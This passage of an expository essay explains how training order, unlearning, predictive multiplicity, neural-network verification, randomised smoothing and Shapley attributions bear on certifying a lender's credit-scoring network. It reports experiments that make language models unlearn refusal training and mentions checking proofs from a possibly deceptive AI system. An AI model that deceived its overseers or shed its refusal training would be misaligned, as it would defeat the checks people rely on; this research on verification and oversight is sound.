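With x = 1 and μ = 1, the minimum is θ = (y + θ_prev)/2, halfway between the new answer and the old weight. Starting from 0, training on A then B gives 0.5 and then 0.25, while training on B then A gives 0 and then 0.5. Fitting both examples at once with the same penalty gives 1/3, whatever their order in the file. The two staged models are trained on the same data, but the BA model's prediction is twice the AB model's because the later stage has more influence.

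There is a formula for what happens when two of the small steps that train a network change places. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives it as

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where η is the step size, g is the slope of each stage's error and H is its curvature, all measured at the starting weights. In the one-weight model without the penalty, η = 0.05 gives a difference of −0.01, and a direct calculation agrees: A then B ends at 0.09, B then A at 0.10. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked the formula on real networks and found the measured gap within 1% of the predicted one for step sizes up to 0.01.

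The formula becomes less reliable as the number of steps grows. Reversing a list of 10,000 loans takes almost 50 million swaps of neighbouring loans, and the formula doesn't show whether their effects cancel or add up. Sweeney used it to predict which order of two data sets would leave a language model with the lower error on a third. For instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time after one step on each data set and 73.1% after 20. In a larger set of trials on a Llama model, it was right 65.3% of the time after 50 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Real training runs take many thousands of steps, so this part of the theory loses its predictive power long before a run ends.

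### From weights to behaviour

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Renumbering the units in a hidden layer, and moving their connections with them, can produce a very different list of weights that computes exactly the same function. A better test is to average the two networks' weights in varying proportions and see whether the error rises along the way. If it stays flat, the networks are in the same valley of the loss landscape, and if it rises, there is a barrier between them.

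In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights but with different data orders and random image alterations. For all but the smallest network, averaging the weights of the two trained copies produced a network that did no better than guessing. This rise in error disappeared when the copies shared the first part of their training, provided they split after about 3% of training for a small network and 20% for a larger one. The data used early in training therefore seem to determine which region of low-error weights the network ends up in.

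Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from training. They changed as little as one weight early in training, ran both copies on identical data in identical order, and still found a barrier between them at the end. The same change made later had no such effect. They also found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general. Finding a relation between the two is part of Pinch's problem, and on this evidence no simple one exists.

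Hardware also introduces small disturbances. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, but adding the two fours first gives 1010. Large training jobs split their sums across many processors, and the grouping can vary from run to run. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) lists this among the causes of variation, and its Go-playing benchmark varied considerably even when the random seed (the number that fixes all the program's random choices) stayed the same. Differences this small can matter. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between two runs as changing the seed, although the result depended on how long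 training lasted.

A useful definition of "functionally the same" has to allow for some difference in outputs and state how much, because the order of training data leaves traces in a language model's outputs. Language models memorise text better when it comes later in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this to test more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of public models, correlating the probabilities each gave to training texts with the order in which the original model was trained on them. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a correlation arising by accident was at most about one in a hundred million. A model trained on the same texts in reverse order would presumably show the opposite trend, so someone with the ordered list of texts could tell the two models apart by querying them. The effect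 on any one text is faint, though, and would hardly matter to a lender.

### Order and unlearning

The strongest theorem on the subject concerns unlearning, the removal of chosen training data from a finished model. Pinch cites it as proof that his statement is false for one class of models and credits a group at MIT, though its authors were at Princeton. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual goal of retrain equivalence, which means that, after unlearning, the model's predictions differ from those of a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data by no more than ε, measured as an average squared difference over test inputs. Retraining achieves this by definition but takes a lot of computation. "Local" methods take less, and use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. The simplest, gradient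 ascent, takes steps that raise the error on that data.

Suppose someone wants the one-weight model to forget stage A. The target is θ = 0, the weight that retraining on B alone gives. Each ascent step with η = 0.05 changes the weight by 0.05 × 2(θ − 1), which multiplies its distance from 1 by 1.1. The gap between the two models also grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

| Ascent steps | Trained A then B | Trained B then A | Gap |
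|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −4.05 | −2.36 | 1.68 |

The right number of steps is three for one model and seven for the other. Someone who knew the training history could stop each model correctly, but a rule that doesn't use the history has to stop both at the same step, which will be wrong for at least one.

The theorem extends this to linear models with many weights. Write Δ_t for the difference between the two weight vectors after t steps, and X for the matrix of k forgotten inputs. Both models take the same kind of step on the same data, so the correct answers cancel when one subtracts one update from the other. What remains is

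Δ_t = (I + M)Δ_{t−1}, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

In directions that the forgotten data do not touch, M is zero and the gap stays as it was. In the directions they do touch, M stretches it at every step. Yu and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from continuous distributions, the initial gap has a part in those directions with probability one. They also prove that a large enough test set will reveal it. Beyond some number of steps, the average squared difference d_t between the two models' predictions satisfies

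d_t ≥ c(1 + ρ)^{2t},

where c and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data, the step size and the initial gap. Once d_t exceeds 4ε, the two models cannot both be within ε of a single retrained model.

The method still fails if each training order gets its own retrained target, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the models move apart without limit. A more serious reservation is that gradient ascent on a squared error eventually drives any model away from any sensible target, as the last row of the table shows, so the long-run result is partly due to the crude method. Practitioners stop early, so they need to know whether order makes a difference within the first few steps. Yu and colleagues tested this on language models.

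They took five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three kept their order. They then made the models unlearn the refusals, using either gradient ascent or one of two methods that modify its loss function. The results for different orders diverged within a few steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 if the refusal stage had come first and by 2.9 if it had come last. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in their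 results, the models forgot refusals most slowly when the refusal stage had come last, although they mention only one exception in the text.

The researchers did not repeat the runs on the large models because of the cost, so chance may account for part of those differences. They repeated the runs on one small model with four seeds, and the results still differed clearly between training orders in the first steps. In a smaller experiment on how deep the forgetting went, they taught a model two wordings of an unsafe answer and then made it unlearn one. The other wording also faded in two of the six training orders but survived in the other four.

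Yu and colleagues limit their theorem to models trained in stages and to local unlearning methods. They exclude methods that consult the retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified unlearning, which offers formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a lender that trains once on shuffled records. A lender that updates last year's network with this year's loans comes much closer to meeting its conditions. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) finds that the order of successive unlearning edits also changes the result.

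### Equally accurate networks that disagree about a person

Training without stages doesn't remove the problem. Equally good models can still give different results, which is one of the applicant's grounds for a challenge. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A related term, underspecification, describes the cause, which is that the data and the accuracy target do not single out one model.

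Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often equally accurate medical-imaging models disagree about a patient. They trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of task and design, and varied only the random starting weights of the last layer within each group. In their main comparison of 1,000 networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the starting weights alone made the 50 networks disagree about the diagnosis in 1.2% of cases in one blood-cell group and 50% in one breast-ultrasound group.

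Data order produces about as much variation as starting weights do. For a language model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0072 when only the order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to rank the causes. There also seems to be no good order that a developer could find once and reuse. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten runs in ninety ways. A run's original performance barely predicted how well its order worked with other starting weights, or how well its starting weights worked with other orders.

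*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026), a preprint on small networks that read handwritten digits, reports the experiment closest to Pinch's problem. Both networks in a pair began with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then received identical training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the networks still disagreed on about 3.1% of test images. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 further steps, disagreement was still 2.9%. A deliberately designed order can have a far larger effect. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports 99.5% test accuracy on a modular arithmetic problem with two fixed orders and 0.30% with ordinary shuffling of the same examples. That is one preprint on an artificial task,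 and a lender's files are unlikely to contain anything like it.

As a rule of thumb, two networks from ordinary training runs disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) finds that this roughly holds even when the runs differ only in data order. The reason is calibration. If 70% of runs choose an answer in cases where that answer is right 70% of the time, a run matches the correct answer as often as it matches another run. Mutlu's pairs disagreed almost twice as often as the rule predicts, which suggests that reversing whole stages has a more lasting effect than reshuffling does. The lender cannot rely on the rule either, because it refuses applicants who have a 75% chance of repaying, so its decisions are not calibrated in this sense. It would have to train several networks and count how often their decisions differ.

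*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes measures for doing this one person at a time. One is the chance that two networks drawn from the set give the person different decisions. For the applicant whom 30 of 100 networks approve and 70 refuse, it is 42%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that people from minority groups bear a disproportionate share of this variation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that blaming chance draws attention away from the people who are accountable. That seems right here, since the lender chose to train only one network.

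### What stays the same

Average performance varies much less between training runs than individual decisions do. Jordan trained image classifiers 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. With the longest training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, almost entirely because of which images happened to be in that set. When Jordan split the test set in two, the top quarter of networks on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other half. The estimated variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores. Results for individual images were less stable. For example, 36% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. A supervisor who wants an error rate can therefore mostly ignore the order of the data, but that order can change the decision for an applicant near the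 cut-off. Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different distribution, which is the situation a lender faces after a recession.

Mathematics gives firmer guarantees for simpler models. A training procedure has algorithmic stability if changing one training example changes the result only slightly. Suppose the error is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and smooth, its slope never exceeds L, and the steps are small enough. Run the training twice from the same start, with data sets that differ in one customer. A step on a record they share cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. The step on the differing record can separate them by at most 2ηL, so after one pass

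‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ 2ηL.

This bound helps with the former customer's question about his own record. It hardly helps with Pinch's question, because a reversed list differs from the original at almost every training step, so for 10,000 loans the same argument gives a bound about 10,000 times weaker. For neural networks the argument fails at an earlier point, because the error is not convex, so a training step on a shared record can widen the gap.

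Research on the loss landscape, which is how a network's error varies with its weights, offers less formal evidence. Some networks are separated by a barrier of higher error that disappears once researchers renumber the hidden units so that the two networks line up. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that a renumbering computed from two finished runs also connects other networks from the same two low-error regions. This suggests that many apparently different solutions are closely related networks whose units are numbered differently. But the absence of a barrier shows only that two networks have similar average error, and they may still disagree about particular people.

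The most practical of these results is that a training run can come out the same every time if developers fix the seed, the data order, the software and the order in which numbers are added. Kwok and colleagues depended on such deterministic runs. An auditor could then replay the lender's training and confirm that the declared data produced the network in use. The chosen data order would still be arbitrary. To address this, Lockfisch and colleagues recommend training many networks, automating the cases on which they agree and sending the rest to a human expert.

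### Keeping a certificate after retraining

Suppose an assurer has certified that the lender's decision rule d fails on at most a share ε of applications, and the lender then retrains and gets d′. If the two rules differ on at most a share δ of applications from the same operating conditions, then

Pr[(x, d′(x)) ∈ B] ≤ ε + δ,

because the new rule can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. The lender can estimate δ by running both networks on recent applications and counting. It does not need to know who repaid, so refused applicants count as well. With a certified rate of 2% and disagreement on 1.5% of applications, the new rate is at most 3.5%, before allowing for sampling error. This takes ordinary statistics and no theory of training, which is a partial answer to Pinch.

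Even if δ were zero, an assurer would have to check some findings again, such as a certification of the reasons given to applicants. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on all the data, although gender influenced one of them while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

A count is not enough to support a strict claim. Suppose a proof shows that the old network scores every applicant whose instalment exceeds her income at 0.75 or below. If the new network's scores never differ from the old ones by more than 0.03 on any input, such an applicant scores at most 0.78, which is below the cut-off of 0.80, so the certificate still holds. One could try to prove that limit by comparing two finished networks, but Pinch's problem requires a way to derive it from the data and the training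 procedure before the second network exists. Without such a method, the lender has to repeat the check every time it retrains.

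## Proofs that a trained network stays within set limits

Proving that no applicant whose instalment exceeds her income scores above 0.75 is a typical task for neural-network verification. The user supplies a finished network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ S, for every x in X,

or to find an x in X whose output lies outside S. Here X contains every application in which the monthly instalment exceeds the recorded monthly income, and S contains every score up to 0.75. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The verifier may also run out of time without an answer, which is no evidence against the network.

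### How a verifier works

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes a linear formula, which standard algorithms can check easily. An exact solver could therefore check every combination of active and inactive units, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

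*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that skips most of these cases. The solver gives each unit two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU relation. It corrects the violations with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It only occasionally has to assume that a unit is active or inactive, and if the assumption leads to a contradiction, it tries the other.

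Interval bounds are cheaper but cruder. The verifier carries only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit from layer to layer. Take a network with one input and two identical units, one subtracted from the other:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ − h₂.

The output y = h₁ − h₂ is always 0. For x in [0, 1], each unit lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁, and the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁, which gives y a range of [−1, 1]. This range is correct but useless, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x and cannot be 0 and 1 at the same time. A verifier that keeps formulas instead of ranges gets h₁ = x and h₂ = x, since both units are active throughout, and therefore y = x − x = 0.

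This is harder when a unit can be either active or inactive. Suppose x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], so that max(0, x) has a kink in the middle of the range. Linear relaxation encloses the kinked function between two straight lines,

αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,

where the verifier may choose any slope α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂ gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

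With α = 0, the upper limit on y is 1, which is no better than interval bounds. With α = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the limit is 1/2. By symmetry, y is at least −1/2. If the specification allows outputs between −0.6 and 0.6, these bounds complete the proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes such bounds by gradient ascent in much larger networks.

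If the limit allows only 0.1 either way, the verifier needs branch and bound, which splits the problem at x = 0. Both units are inactive on the left, where y = 0 − 0, and active on the right, where y = x − x, so y is exactly 0 in both branches. In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for every branch, drops the branches where the bounds already prove the property, and splits the others again. Someone who knew that the two units were copies could skip the splitting, and researchers have tried to use such knowledge of a network's inner workings to shorten larger proofs.

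### ACAS Xu and the worst case

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their inputs are the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and their output is advice that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should turn. The researchers proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Their checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

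The same paper reports that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it is false. Add up one such unit per clause, and the network reaches the full count only if some assignment satisfies the whole puzzle. Two more units per variable can compute min(a, 1 − a), which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1, and so rule out values in between. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind fast, which most computer scientists think impossible.

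Tools can still solve many of these problems in practice, despite the bad worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles encoded in roughly this way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Three tools also answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They found counterexamples for 47 of those questions, so some of the networks break some of the rules people want them to obey.

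### What the tools can now handle

Thirteen tools entered the competition. The winner answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One deliberately simple entry searches for counterexamples, then tries linear relaxation without branching. It found almost as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 544 proofs. Branch and bound probably explains much of the difference in proofs. The winner's results on seven sets of questions show that size does not predict difficulty well.

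| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
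| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that NP-completeness makes exact verification intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. This is wrong as a limit on what tools can prove. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has more than 13 million ReLUs. The properties vary in difficulty, however, and the easiest allow only one pixel to change. When the permitted changes are small, few units can switch between active and inactive, so relaxation may decide the property with little branching. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases.

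The claim is more accurate for the harder task of calculating exactly what share of the inputs in a region fail, rather than whether any do. Levy and Perl describe an algorithm that does this for the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks but ran out of time after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe the limit more accurately in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, where they write that robustness verifiers can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. A credit-scoring network with a few dozen inputs is small by both measures, so our lender has a good chance of getting its proof.

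Developers can also train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this makes it less accurate. The competition included 60 questions about six image classifiers trained this way. One of them, tested on small colour photographs, classifies 84% correctly. A verifier can prove for only 66% of the photographs that the answer is correct and stays correct when every colour value may shift by up to 2 levels out of 255. For shifts of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design classifies 57% correctly, and a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct for 35%. Even for these networks, verification timed out on 5% of 60,000 test questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

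### Whether the proof itself is right

Verifiers are software and can contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The organisers usually do not know the true answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have found a better method for transformers, or it may be wrong. The benchmark cannot show which is true, because its designers filtered out most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

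Rounding is another weak point, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after each operation. Ladner and colleagues concede that no check of such borderline cases is independent of the software that runs the network. If the lender knows that the rounding error is smaller than 0.001, it can allow for it by proving a limit of 0.749 when it needs 0.75. For bugs in the verifier, the better remedy is to have it output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal.

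Verifiers also need the network's weights. Levy and Perl call this an insurmountable barrier for proprietary commercial models. That seems too strong, because the lender has its own weights, and a supervisor with the legal power to demand them could also run the verifier.

### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing gets around the weights by changing the decision rule. The operator adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input x, runs the classifier f on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Call this new rule g. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, no change to x smaller than

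R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The least stable classifier with a given p divides the inputs along a straight boundary. If noisy copies land on the winning side with probability p, that boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away, and x has to move the whole distance before the vote is tied.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is about 0.32. The theorem measures a change by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. VGG16 takes images with 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of 0.32 to one value, or of about 0.0008 to every value, which is about a fifth of one step on a 0 to 255 brightness scale.

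The method only needs to query the network, so it works for networks of any size. But the certificate covers only g, so an operator who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. The operator also has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Sampling can also bound how often a system fails in use, but that bound applies to the failure rate, not to every change within R. A certified answer can still be wrong. If g wrongly refuses our applicant, the certificate guarantees that g will still refuse her after any correction to her file within R.

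### What a specification can express

Robustness to small pixel changes is a favourite of verification research partly because it is easy to write down:

class(x′) = class(x), whenever every pixel of x′ is within ε of the same pixel of x.

Every term is a number or a comparison. A carmaker would rather prove that the network reports a pedestrian for every image x that shows one, but nobody can write down the set of images that show a pedestrian. If somebody could, the carmaker could use that definition instead of the network. Bensalem and colleagues give the lack of specifications as one reason machine-learning models are unlikely to reach the ultra-high reliability that engineers can achieve in conventional systems.

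Researchers therefore replace the concept with something they can compute. For one set of questions in the competition, a second network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the distance estimated from each image matches. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but not every possible view of a vehicle. Another set starts from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and checks that an object recogniser gives the same answer when the camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For the sentence classifiers, researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them. A proof that the network gives the same answer throughout the box gives little assurance about rewordings that fall outside it, and a counterexample inside the box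 may not correspond to any sentence.

"Creditworthy" has the same problem as "pedestrian", but some of the lender's other wishes are easy to formalise. Suppose that x and x′ are identical except that x′ has the higher income. The lender may want a proof that

f(x′) ≥ f(x), for every such pair,

so that earning more never lowers anyone's score. This compares two runs of the network, which the competition's old specification language could not express directly. The version released in 2026 can. In one set of 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic in a similar sense, four tools found a counterexample every time, so developers should not take this property for granted. The lender could also prove that changing the field for gender alone never changes the score. That is weaker than showing that the network does not use gender by proxy, because whether income or occupation acts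 as a proxy depends on facts about the population that are not in the weights.

Some properties can be enforced by a simple rule applied after the network, so the network itself doesn't need to be verified. For example, the lender can add a rule that refuses any application whose instalment exceeds the applicant's income. The whole system then satisfies that limit whatever the network outputs, even after retraining. A verifier is useful for properties that no simple rule can enforce, such as monotonicity.

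Such a guard needs more than one line of code in a moving vehicle, because whether an action is safe depends on what happens next. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, builds "shields" that override a controller's unsafe actions, and tests them in simulated vehicles. To work out which actions are too risky in a car park, the shield needs a model of how the car responds and how a pedestrian may move, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

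### Proofs about the world outside the network

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, extends this design to AI systems in general. It has three parts. A world model W describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which outcomes count as harmful. A verifier then has to prove a statement such as

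Pr[harm, if the system acts in W] ≤ ε.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme along these lines in 2024, called Safeguarded AI.

The best argument for the proposal is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could design a controller for an electricity grid and write a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. If the system is deceptive or mistaken, the check fails and nobody uses the design. NP-completeness is less of an obstacle here because it concerns arbitrary networks, and engineers can insist on designs that are easy to verify. AI may also make the tools much easier to build. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers had an AI coding assistant write over two months. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344,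 and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

The power grid is a good candidate because most of its world model already exists. The power flowing into each node must equal the power flowing out, and each line has a known thermal limit. In the competition's power-grid questions, a neural network predicts how to run the grid, and the verifier checks whether violations of such constraints stay within a tolerance. The winner settled 68 of the 69 questions.

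Critics object that nobody can prove that W matches the world. Another set of 80 questions in the competition concerns the stability of a small drone. The winner answered all of them, but the proof is about a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, and it does not cover the difference between the network and the drone. The basic laws of physics are very well tested, but they do not simply close such gaps, because engineers do not derive the behaviour of a material or a fluid from them step by step. They choose approximations that suit the case and fit them to measurements. Proving that a program damages nothing elsewhere would also require describing everything it might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's servers.

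Supporters reply that every safety argument, including one based on tests, relies on a model of the world, and that a proof at least requires people to state that model. The model can be inexact as long as it allows for a range of behaviour wide enough to include the system's real behaviour, and monitors can switch the system to a safe fallback when measurements leave that range. Some supporters also seek proofs of narrower properties than safe behaviour in general, namely that software has no security holes and that chips do not leak their keys. In these cases, engineers control most of what the model has to describe.

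This reply is convincing for grids and chips, where engineers have measured the relevant quantities for decades and can notice when the model goes wrong. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees, which is too sweeping for a narrow statement about ACAS Xu but seems fair for a whole vehicle in city traffic. For the lender, W would have to describe how borrowers' incomes and repayments change over the life of a loan. If W allowed for a range of behaviour wide enough to include a severe recession, the lender could probably prove very little about who will repay.

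## Theorems about explanations, reasons and ways to change a decision

Our applicant, who scored 0.74 against a cut-off of 0.80, may ask why the lender refused her, whether it used a protected characteristic such as her sex, and what would have got her the loan. Researchers have turned each question into mathematics and proved results about what an answer can establish. A small scorecard illustrates most of them. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if

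3A + 2S − 4D ≥ 3,

where A is 1 for an old account, S is 1 for savings, D is 1 for a past default, and each is otherwise 0.

### Attributions

The usual answer to "why" is a set of attributions, one score per feature. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To find the value for income, take a random person from a reference group, replace her features with our applicant's one at a time in random order, and note how far the score moves when income changes. The average movement is the Shapley value. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write it as

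φᵢ = Σ_R [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] · (v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)),

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set R that leaves out feature i. The term v(R) is the average score when the features in R have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference group.

For a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points on that factor minus the group's average points. This is the shortfall described in the commentary to Regulation B with the sign reversed, so Shapley values extend the official method to networks. A lender can therefore reasonably argue for using them in its notices, but it still has to choose a comparison group, and that choice can change the order of the reasons.

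Exact values are hard to compute. With 30 features, each value is a sum over about 537 million sets, and the general problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Most tools therefore estimate the values. Boetius and colleagues instead use the bounding methods of neural-network verifiers to compute a lower and an upper limit for each value, and split the sets of features into smaller families until the limits are close enough. For a linear model, the two limits are equal without any splitting.

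Even an exact attribution reveals less than people tend to assume. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a rich enough class of models, someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than guessing when they predict how the output responds to a change in one feature, for instance whether a higher income would raise the score.

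Their theorem covers complete, linear methods. A complete method gives attributions that sum to the applicant's score minus the reference group's average. A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Shapley values and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The proof also assumes that the feature can vary within some range around the applicant's value and that the reference group includes values outside that range. For any chosen behaviour inside the range, the class must contain models that behave that way and still have enough freedom to bend outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy these assumptions.

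The proof is easiest to see when income is the only feature. If our applicant scores 0.74 and the reference group averages 0.70, completeness forces the attribution to be 0.04. One network's score might rise with income around her $40,000 and another's might fall, but both get 0.04 as long as both average 0.70 over the group. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting a falling score and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Then

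sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

This is a worst case, and attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and varying features by up to a tenth of their range. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both on the direction of a feature's effect and on whether the feature had much effect. On simple tabular data, methods that use only inputs close to the applicant's could do better. The researchers suggest querying the model repeatedly, which here means raising the income field in steps and watching the score. If a verifier has already proved that the score never falls as income rises, the lender knows the direction of the effect without any attribution.

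An attribution can therefore support a notice that payment history lowered the applicant's score the most relative to a stated group, but not advice to earn more. An attribution of zero to sex does not show that the network ignores sex.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set R of the applicant's features that settles the decision whatever the other features are:

d(x′) = d(x), for every x′ that agrees with x on R.

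Under the scorecard, a past default is a sufficient reason for refusal, because even with an old account and savings the score is only 1. A new account is also a sufficient reason, because the score is then at most 2. Anyone with an old account and no default has at least 3 points and gets the loan. Savings therefore never change a decision, though few readers of the formula would notice this. They still earn two points, and an attribution for the score gives them a share.

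Attributions for the decision itself can mislead in a similar way. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four yes/no features to show that a feature can get a large Shapley value without belonging to any minimal sufficient reason. A rule with that effect gives 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a person with four zeros, the answer is 0, and the last three zeros alone guarantee it. The first feature is in no minimal sufficient reason, yet if all combinations are equally likely, its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases occur with any number of yes/no features. The title overstates the result, because a Shapley value measures an average over other people, and the first feature does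 matter for some of them. But the proof does refute using these values to rank the reasons for one person's decision.

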